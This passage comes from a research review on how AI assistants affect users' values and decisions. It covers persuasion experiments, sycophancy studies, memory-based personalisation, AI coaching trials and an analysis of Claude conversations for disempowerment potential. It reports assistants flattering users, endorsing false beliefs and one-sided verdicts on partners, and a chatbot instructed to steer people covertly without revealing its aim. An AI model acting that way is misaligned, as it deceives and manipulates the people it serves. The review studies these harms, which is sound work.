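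The researchers estimated separately how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards outcomes. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued from and left the other unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the first difference had shrunk by about two-fifths and the second by a quarter.

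Most of the effect nevertheless survived, which is better evidence of a lasting change than Teng's. Some of it may have survived because participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time and remembered their earlier decisions. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the change in moral leaning also affected how people judged social and political policies.

Several things could explain the contrast with Rahman's participants. Lyu's chatbots defended one principle through 20 dilemmas, so participants may have learned an argument they could use again later. Rahman's models may only have brought certain considerations to mind for a few minutes. Rahman's participants also faced a new dilemma and new portraits each time, so they had no earlier answers to repeat.

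### Assistants that agree with the user

An assistant can also affect people's judgement through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy arises partly because developers train assistants on what people like. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) shows that it can grow even when the rater is an automated judge whose instructions stress a well-meant value.

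Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

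A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues describes a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic assistant then rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They trusted the assistant more, rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Both groups called their assistant objective or fair about equally often.

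Cheng and colleagues told the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so it was not a neutral comparison, and some of the gap may come from people who softened after criticism. The experiment shows that people's view of a conflict depends on which side the assistant takes, but not how much worse a flattering assistant is than an even-handed one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral assistant for comparison. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict Cheng's result, which was about whether to apologise, but it suggests that agreement alone may have a smaller effect than the comparison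 with a critical assistant implies.

Sycophancy may leave people's values unchanged but alter how they apply them. A woman who cares about being a fair sister may still care just as much after an assistant wrongly tells her that she was right to keep her mother's ring, but she is now less likely to notice that she was unfair. In Sharma and colleagues' terms, she is acting against her own values because she sees her situation inaccurately.

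*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats this as a sampling problem. If the woman already suspects that her sister is greedy, and the assistant offers only interpretations that fit the suspicion, each one can feel like new evidence, and she becomes more certain without learning anything about her sister. The paper also cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI came away with more extreme attitudes, held them with more certainty, and thought of themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

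Repeated use did not have all these effects. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about situations in which agreement could do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one did not make people less willing to admit that they might be wrong, and did not make them rate themselves more favourably than the average person. It also did not make them significantly more certain of their views.

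People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic assistant weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, leaving them nearly as inclined to ask the AI. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people as before. Both effects are small (effect sizes of about 0.2), but they matter for values because friends and relatives can remind a person of what they used to care about, and an assistant that always agrees is a poor substitute. The sycophantic assistant's advice was also more self-focused than that of the other two assistants.

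Another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say theirs gave the most useful advice. Letting people pick an assistant's style will therefore not protect most of them from flattery.

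### Assistants that ask questions

Some researchers have tried to build assistants that help people explore their priorities. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes a chatbot for people who are still gathering their thoughts before committing to a decision. It adapts its questions to what the person has already said, and is meant to bring together feelings, intuition and analysis. For example, if someone deciding whether to move abroad has talked only about salaries and rents, a question about how they feel might bring up a worry about leaving an elderly father.

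The original chatbot decides by itself when to change the subject. It might misread an omission, since a person who hasn't mentioned their father may have overlooked him or may have already settled the matter with him. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes a version that handles this better. When the conversation becomes lopsided, the chatbot shows the user what it has observed, asks what they make of it and lets them choose what to do next, such as explore their feelings and personal values. It never reveals its own interpretation or which direction it would have taken.

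This design improves on a recommendation because users have to put their priorities into words themselves and can reject the chatbot's picture of them before it influences the rest of the conversation. But the research questions in both studies are about the conversation itself: how people reflect, how they interpret what the chatbot has noticed and which direction they choose. Researchers would have to measure separately whether anyone becomes clearer about their values, and none of the trials described here has shown that anyone does.

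People's own sense of clarity is not enough to show that an assistant has clarified what they value. In one of Ibrahim's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next, but not for giving practical advice or new perspectives. A better test would be whether people could say which goals they were giving up and why, and whether their choices matched those priorities weeks later.

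Asking questions is also not a safeguard in itself. Teng's persuasive chatbot worked largely by asking them. It was instructed to raise considerations "through questions and comparisons", stay polite and never reveal which way it was pushing. Rahman's models gave no recommendations, and people's priorities still changed. An assistant that asks five questions about a career and one about a marriage suggests that the decision is mainly about the career.

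### What separates learning from distortion

A change in values is not a harm in itself. New parents often reorder their priorities, and few of them regard the change as damage. In Lyu's study, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot came to take moral rules more seriously without caring less about outcomes, while the other group came to care more about outcomes without taking rules less seriously. Each group may have learned to appreciate a kind of moral reasoning that it had neglected, but participants should worry that a random draw decided which kind.

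How long a change lasts also doesn't help much in telling whether an assistant clarified or bent someone's values. The shift Rahman reported faded quickly, but a brief look at a neglected consideration can be just what someone needs before deciding. The shift Lyu reported lasted for weeks, which could result from either a good lesson or successful manipulation.

A more useful question is how the change came about. One sign of distortion is that the assistant raises different considerations depending on what the user already wants. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tests for this by using two opening messages for each of 30 tasks, one leaning each way, and rating the considerations the AI raises in reply. When someone is deciding how much dull paid work to do, for example, high pay is a reason to do more and boredom is a reason to do less. If the AI talks about pay to people who lean towards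 more work and about boredom to those who lean towards less, each user gets extra reasons for what they already preferred, even if every reason is true.

Another sign, which concerned Buijsman and colleagues, is that the person doesn't know their view has changed. Most of the people who used the biased autocomplete didn't notice any change, so they had no reason to ask whether they agreed with it. Someone who can say "I used to put my career first, but that question about my father made me reconsider" can ask whether the question was fair.

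The person should also still accept the change after learning how the assistant produced it. A patient may decide that a question about her daughter's wedding was worth asking whatever the assistant's motive, but she may feel differently if she learns that it had instructions to steer patients towards the cheaper treatment. Rahman and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study at the end but did not measure their values again, so nobody knows which answers they would have stood by.

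A direct test would randomly assign people facing their own decisions to one of two assistants that lean in opposite directions, to a balanced assistant, or to time alone with a notebook. Some weeks later, researchers would show participants their answers from before and after the session, explain how each assistant worked, and ask which answer they now accept. It would also help if participants wrote down at the start what would count as a good reason to change their minds, so that they could judge any change by more than their new values.

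## Assistants that adapt to the user, and the user's long-term goals

People who write down their goals before using an assistant can compare any later change of mind with what they wrote. An assistant with a memory could keep that record for them, but a goal they mention once may get lost among hundreds of everyday requests. The outcome depends on what the software stores and how it uses that information.

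### From one conversation to the next

Personalisation means fitting an assistant's answers to one user. The model is usually the same for everyone, but the software saves text about each user and gives some of it to the model with that user's next question.

ChatGPT draws on details that the user asked it to remember and on information from past chats, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. Someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may therefore get a Thai suggestion when they ask what to have for lunch. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system the company began introducing in June 2026, in which a background process goes through many conversations and writes an up-to-date account of the user. Users can read a summary of this account, correct it and say which topics ChatGPT should raise. Removing a detail completely takes more work because, OpenAI warns, it may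 also be in files or connected apps, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

Akbulut and colleagues published the full instructions for the assistants in their five-day trial, which show the process step by step:

1. After a conversation, a model writes a neutral summary of it and a list of facts about the user, in as much detail as possible. It should note that someone has fond childhood memories of eating fondue, for example, and not just that they like fondue.
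2. The model merges these notes with those from earlier conversations.
3. Before the next conversation, the software adds the notes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's first message.
4. The model picks out details that bear on the user's question and works them into its reply.

In the last step, the assistant should use its notes on past conversations without mentioning that it has them. For example, it should recommend the library as a quiet place to study without adding that the user likes quiet places. This keeps the conversation natural, but users can't see which notes have shaped the advice. If an old note describes someone as afraid of risk, they may never find out why the assistant keeps recommending salaried jobs.

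Another group in the trial had an assistant that used a profile instead of conversation notes. Each person answered a long questionnaire, which included questions about their values, aspirations and long-term goals. A model then turned the answers into plain English, so that a score of four out of five for focus became "often stays on task". The instructions for the conversation notes had no separate heading for goals, so the notes would include a goal only if it came up in conversation and the model kept it.

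### A writer who asks every evening for a reason to postpone

Suppose a woman tells her assistant in January that she wants to finish writing a novel by the end of the year. Every evening after that, she asks it for a reason to put off writing until the next day. By March, the assistant's stored text contains one statement of the goal and about sixty requests for an excuse. Its reply will depend on whether it uses the goal or the requests.

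| What the assistant uses | What it can infer | A reply that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evening requests | She likes reassurance and easy evenings | Another good reason to rest |
| Only the goal from January | She wants to write | Encouragement to write tonight, whatever has happened since |
| Both | She may still want the novel, but evenings aren't working | A question about whether another time of day would suit her better |

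She may be making these requests because she is exhausted after work, afraid that the draft is bad, or no longer interested in the book. Loss of interest is less likely than it seems, because people who have dropped a plan seldom need a new excuse every evening. Her requests are therefore a sign that she still cares about the novel, but an assistant can interpret them that way only if it connects them to what she said in January.

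Continuing the pattern is much easier than making that connection. The user has specified exactly what they want tonight, and the request resembles dozens of earlier ones, so a search of past conversations for similar text will mostly turn up more excuses. The user mentioned the goal once, in different words, without specifying what to do when they're tired on a Tuesday in March.

OpenAI's memory tests measure whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current, so they don't cover this problem. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's scores, which rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for preferences and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying current. OpenAI's example of staying current is changing "going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore" after the trip.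 An assistant could pass all three tests by remembering the writer's novel, using the tone she likes and knowing how many months had passed, and still help her postpone the book until December.

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out a person's priorities from past decisions. The researchers simulated a year of calendars for ten users with roles such as chief executive or PhD student. In each of 104 rounds, a model had access to the user's recent decisions and had to accept one of five overlapping events. GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time, far less than the 80% expected from guessing, but its error rate fell by only about 9% between the first and last quarters of the year. A model that the researchers trained to keep and update an explicit list of the user's priorities cut its error rate by 76%.

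An explicit list clearly helps, but the simulated users, unlike the writer, always acted on their priorities. An assistant that excelled at this task might conclude from how she spends her evenings that rest matters more to her than the novel.

### Preferences that change after a life event

A stated goal can also go out of date. If the writer had a baby in March, an assistant that kept urging her to meet a December deadline might be promoting a plan she had given up. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise changes like this.

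Real conversations don't record when a preference changed or why, so the researchers simulated users instead. Their program first set what each user preferred over six months and which life events changed those preferences, then generated conversations to match. One user likes Socratic discussion, which proceeds by questions, until she becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. A conversation mentions the new job but not the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose the best of five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

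The benchmark has 4,245 questions about preferences, some of which changed and some of which did not. Each question about a changed preference has four wrong replies, one of which matches the old preference. If errors were spread evenly, that outdated reply would account for 25% of them. All 25 models in the main test chose it more often than that, in 29.2% of their errors on average and 37.8% at most, and the excess was statistically significant for 23 of the models individually. All 25 were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

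These gaps are modest, and the models also struggled with preferences that hadn't changed, so failing to update adds to a more general difficulty in matching replies to a user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of all questions right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history.

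The researchers then gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, and varied what the models could read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes made from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

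A plain statement of the change helped the models, but giving them all the evidence without distractions did not. People could often identify the new preference without such a statement. When three annotators read the old preference and the conversation about the life event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions.

This also explains why memory tools failed. Many of them search the history for text that resembles the current question, but a conversation about a promotion or a diagnosis may not resemble a question about the preference it changed. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, slightly less often than a random draw (22.1%). Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to about 42% when it had only the search results to read. GPT-4.1 scored about the same with Mem0, a tool that builds up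 memories as conversations arrive, as with the full history (19.9% against 19.3%). For now, users whose lives have changed will do better to tell the assistant how their preferences have changed than to expect it to work this out.

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li, Paranjape and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, daily rhythms, risk and planning. They also named something new they planned to do before the next survey, and rated six preferences it might affect, both before and after. Of 470 such events, 17.5% came with a large change, meaning two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

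An assistant that assumed new preferences after every event would therefore usually be wrong, while one that never did would miss a change after about one event in six. The true effect of the events may be smaller, because some ratings would have changed over two weeks anyway. Neither the survey nor the benchmark is mainly about life goals, which may change more slowly than tastes in food or conversation.

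### Profiles that make an assistant more agreeable

Storing more about a user can also increase sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic when the models had no information about the user, and how many percentage points that rate changed when they had the student's past chats or a short profile made from them.

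| Model | No information | With past chats | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Adding unrelated conversations also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini, so some of the effect did not depend on information about the user. The result for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that a model can use a profile without becoming more sycophantic.

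*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares models that use a memory system with models that read the earlier chats directly. The chats were simulated, and in them the user expressed a misconception. The memory systems tended to make the models more sycophantic, and the step that extracts notes from the chats increased sycophancy substantially. One possible reason is that a short note records what the user believed but leaves out the grounds for doubting it.

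Assistants can then bring up such notes where they don't belong. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) covers cases where a model relies on beliefs, preferences and decisions from memory when the new task calls for facts or more recent information. *PersistBench* (2026) also tests whether models flatter the self-image that a profile implies, or defer to expertise the user has claimed. If the writer once said she works best under pressure, an assistant could cite this in October as a reason for her to wait a little longer.

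### Five days and four weeks with a personalised assistant

Personalising an assistant's answers may not change the user. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to an assistant with conversation notes, one with a questionnaire profile, or one with no personal information. Participants rated both personalised assistants as much more tailored to them than the one with no personal information (effect sizes of 0.67 and 0.79).

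It hardly affected how close they felt to the assistant. Closeness rose in every group, by an effect size of 0.19 per session, while the average differences between groups were 0.08 or less. Participants in all groups also reported that their conversations became deeper and more intimate over time (0.12 per session). However, the researchers' count of personal details in the messages rose somewhat faster in the group with conversation notes. These participants did not report sharing more than the others, so people may not notice how much they tell an assistant that remembers past conversations.

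In the last day's test with household items, neither kind of personalisation made people accept significantly more impossible suggestions (0.05 and 0.07), but the group with conversation notes accepted more of the plausible ones (0.17). This was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be chance. On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the assistant's advice (−0.35 and −0.41). No conversation notes existed yet, so the instruction to personalise, rather than anything the assistant had remembered, may have put people off.

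By the end of the trial, participants were also more comfortable asking an AI for advice than asking a friend (a difference of 0.62) or an expert (0.66). Comfort with asking people fell in the group without personalisation and the group with conversation notes, but not in the group with questionnaire profiles. The questionnaire group ended up more comfortable asking an expert than the group without personalisation was (a difference of 0.29). Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an assistant working from a large file on someone feels like a machine, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so replaces people more easily.

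Most of the changes were therefore associated with repeated use rather than personalisation. But every group used an assistant, and the topic changed each day, from the foundations of a good relationship to planning a difficult conversation. Some of the rise in closeness and sharing may have come from the topics.

A longer trial also found that memory by itself had little effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act warm and seek a relationship with some people, and act cool and formal with others. They also randomised whether it could read earlier chats. Participants noticed this memory, and it led them to see the AI as slightly more of a friend, but it had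 no effect on how engaging they found the AI or on their emotional and social health.

The AI's manner had larger effects. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. This sadness grew over the month in all groups, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which was more common with the relationship-seeking versions.

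An assistant that adapts to what people do would have trouble detecting this. Someone who opens the app every evening may enjoy it and benefit a lot from it, or may have come to want the conversations without doing either. The writer's sixty visits are just as ambiguous.

### Whether AI coaches help people follow through

An assistant could also start from the goal and help the user pursue it, as a human coach does. Few sound trials measure what people have achieved weeks later. The 13 studies of AI coaches in *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* mostly used older language-processing or rule-based chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* describes experiments of two and four weeks with chatbots that gave prewritten replies. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial of a modern chatbot with 543 people, but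 the trial measured features of the goals, such as how specific they were and how committed people felt to them. In a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, reported in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), the chatbot temporarily lost access to the app in which people logged their meals.

In the longest trial, which is also one of the oldest, Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022) followed students at a British business school for ten months in 2019 and 2020 (*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*). Half had a chatbot coach that predated today's language models, and half had only an information sheet. Average scores for goal attainment rose from 26.1 to 41.1 with the chatbot and from 27.2 to 35.0 without it. In an earlier trial of the same length, students with human coaches also finished at about 41.

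The similar final scores don't show that the chatbot was as good as a human coach, because no one randomly assigned students to one or the other and the trials took place two years apart. The comparison with the information sheet is fairer, but 120 of the 268 students in the chatbot trial did not provide complete data. If students who were failing at their goals were more likely to drop out of the chatbot group, the chatbot would look better than it was.

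In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested a modern model over a shorter period. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three goals for the coming month after a conversation of about 22 minutes with an AI coach running on Claude Sonnet, after a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no help. Two weeks later, 323 people who had passed attention checks rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help.

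The coach was better than no help (effect size 0.33, p = 0.016), but it did not clearly beat the questionnaire (0.08, p = 0.54). Much of its benefit may therefore come from spending 20 minutes thinking about one's goals, which a questionnaire can also prompt. However, the questionnaire kept people on it for at least 20 minutes, and 53 of them gave up before finishing. Those who remained may have been unusually persistent, which could hide an advantage for the coach. About 40% of the goals set with the coach had nothing to do with work, compared with 11% and 13% in the other groups, because the coach was instructed to follow the user's own priorities.

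People who had talked to the coach felt more accountable for their goals than those who had filled in the questionnaire (0.43). Schimpf and colleagues consider this the coach's clearest advantage, although it did not produce significantly more progress overall. They also measured self-concordance, which is close to authenticity. It is the extent to which people pursue a goal because they value or enjoy it rather than out of guilt or outside pressure. The three groups did not differ in self-concordance. The participants had all chosen their own goals, which may have left little room for improvement.

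## What 1.5 million conversations show about handing over judgement

In experiments on advice and coaching, researchers tell people what to discuss, so the results can't show how often people hand over their judgement unprompted. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in ordinary use, in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

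### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. The definition leaves out how much power or freedom the person has, so a millionaire whose adviser deceives them counts as more disempowered than a prisoner who understands their position and acts on their own values.

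The paper's main example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. Or the person might know the facts but, under pressure they don't notice, come to rank economic needs above the environment, even though they care more about the environment. In the third case, the person knows the facts and their own values but lacks time, so they leave the public comment to the assistant, which misstates their view. An assistant would equally disempower someone who puts jobs first if it pressed them to put the environment first.

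A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did afterwards, and researchers would need to know both to tell whether any of this has happened. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measure disempowerment potential, which they compare to a doctor's position. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health, which creates the potential for harm even if the doctor always acts as the patient would wish.

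Reality distortion potential arises when an assistant's answers could give the user false beliefs. Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, and action distortion potential arises when the user lets the assistant make decisions or choose actions that depend on values. The last two count cases where the user hands over judgement, whether or not it turns out badly. Someone who repeatedly asks for help with messages to a partner can be counted even if they are glad to have sent every one.

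### How the researchers rated the conversations

The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without reading them individually. The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 of 1,499,397, or 7.35%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely. If the potential was at least moderate, it looked for signs that harm had occurred.
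3. The same model described what the user and the assistant had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

In a mild case of handing over value judgements, the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on a moral question. In a moderate case, the user regularly treats the assistant as the judge of right and wrong. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant.

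To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases, so the check is a poor measure of how often the model wrongly rates a harmless conversation as having severe potential. Such errors matter because severe ratings are rare. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated just 1% of the screened conversations as severe for reality distortion, it would have produced about 1,100 false alarms, nearly as many as all the severe cases it reported.

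The screening step, by contrast, lowers the counts. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded 12% of those that the full analysis rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

### How often conversations carried the potential for harm

The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the research. The last four rows list circumstances that might make harm more likely.

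| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
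| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, more than any other severe kind. At the moderate level, action distortion potential was the most common. Its severe rate was low, perhaps partly because the scale reserves "severe" for people who hand over many decisions across different parts of life, which a single conversation will rarely show.

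The rate varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. About 40% of conversations involved software, which helps explain the low overall rates.

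Conversations with severe reality distortion potential are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The rates do not show what share of people are affected, because one person may account for many of these conversations. They could also miss someone who hands over a little more judgement each week without ever having a conversation that looks severe.

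### Scripts for private messages and verdicts on partners

In conversations that put users' beliefs at risk, the assistant usually endorsed something the user already thought and seldom invented a falsehood. Some users believed that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them and offered technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In less severe cases, it claimed to know from emojis or the timing of texts that someone was in love with the user, sometimes giving a percentage. Most of these conversations escalated, as users built further claims on each endorsement.

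Conversations about value judgements were more repetitive. Users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The assistant, which had heard only the user's side, called the partner toxic or narcissistic and sometimes told the user to leave. It didn't ask what the user thought a good relationship required. Almost all of these users had asked the assistant to judge, and few disputed its answer.

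When users asked what to do, the assistant most often gave them a complete script. In one group of conversations, users returned 50 to 100 times or more to ask for their next message to a romantic interest. The assistant supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Users questioned this kind of help more often than they questioned moral verdicts, but most accepted it.

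But the category is broad. One group rated moderate for action distortion contained about 50 conversations in which people asked for finished news articles to publish on social platforms. These users contributed little to the writing, but there is no obvious sign that publishing the articles went against their values.

The model also flagged signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship, and most of them kept believing it. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that seemed at odds with their values. Many had sent a message the assistant drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

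Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the assistant. False alarms could instead make the figures too high, and the researchers could check this part of the analysis against only a handful of real examples. They found no cases of actual value judgement distortion, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method depended on users recognising the problem and mentioning it. Teng and colleagues used a chatbot to shift people's moral judgements, and those people probably wouldn't have complained in a transcript either.

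### Four amplifying factors

Sharma and colleagues use the term amplifying factors for circumstances that are not disempowering in themselves but may make it more likely:

- **Authority projection:** the user treats the assistant's judgement as superior to their own. Some called it a mentor, others "Master".
- **Attachment:** the user has a strong emotional bond with the assistant, most often as a substitute for a therapist or a romantic partner.
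- **Reliance and dependency:** the user seems to need the assistant to get through the day. One summary describes people asking whether to shower or eat first.
- **Vulnerability:** the user is in a crisis, a major upheaval or isolation.

In general, the more severe a factor was, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and the more often that potential seemed to have turned into harm. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to harm.

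Part of this pattern may come from the method. The same model rated both the factors and the potential from the same text, and a plea such as "tell me what to do" counts towards both authority projection and action distortion. The authority projection ratings also include more severe cases than moderate ones, which is odd. In some of the rated cases, the user had made the assistant play the servant, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

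*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a response to the study, compares these categories with a set of teaching objectives for AI users. It finds that the objectives fit the three kinds of distortion better than they fit the amplifying factors, because they address mistakes in using AI more than emotional ties to it. Explaining how the software works might make people less inclined to treat it as an authority, but the paper calls this speculative and reports no known direct evidence for it.

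### The rise between 2024 and 2025

To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. They sampled 563,612 of them from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

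The rate began to rise sharply shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It climbed over several months instead of jumping on their release, which suggests that the new models weren't the only cause. A shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole rise either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

The people who give feedback, or their reasons for giving it, may have changed. As models improve, users have fewer basic failures to report, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. The share of thumbs-up ratings in the sample rose from 76% to 84% over the period, which fits this explanation. Signs of vulnerability increased too, but users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles. The data can't separate these causes, so the rise doesn't establish that Claude became more harmful or that a typical user became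 more dependent on it.

### What users gave a thumbs-up

In the same feedback, users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of all rated conversations. The share was higher for those with moderate or severe potential, and this held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across topics, so the difference doesn't seem to arise because users rate personal conversations higher than failed coding attempts.

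Approval was well below average when users appeared to have made a judgement or taken an action that went against their values. It stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

The data don't follow anyone over time, so they can't show that people like handing over their judgement at first and regret it later. Expressions of regret were among the signs of harm in actions and judgements, so low ratings in those conversations are almost inevitable. The result for judgements is especially uncertain because the researchers never found a clear example to check that category against.

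The higher approval of flagged conversations is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked what they thought. Users rate only some conversations, and the researchers linked each rating to the whole conversation, which may have pleased the user for some other reason. The finding does show that disempowerment potential seldom puts users off enough to lower their ratings.

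Sharma and colleagues also compared each topic's popularity from month to month with how often its conversations had moderate or severe potential. The two rose together for mental health (a correlation of 0.92) and personal relationships (0.83), while for software one rose as the other fell (−0.92). These correlations come from only about 14 months of data, and any two quantities that rise steadily over a year will be correlated. They also point out that the pattern could arise even if users disliked such conversations on every topic, as long as they disliked them less on some topics than on others.

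### What a preference model rewarded

Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which learns from human choices to score answers, rather than directly on each thumbs-up. To find out whether such a model would favour disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations, each ending where the assistant could give one. They kept the 360 in which a model instructed to give disempowering answers did so most reliably.

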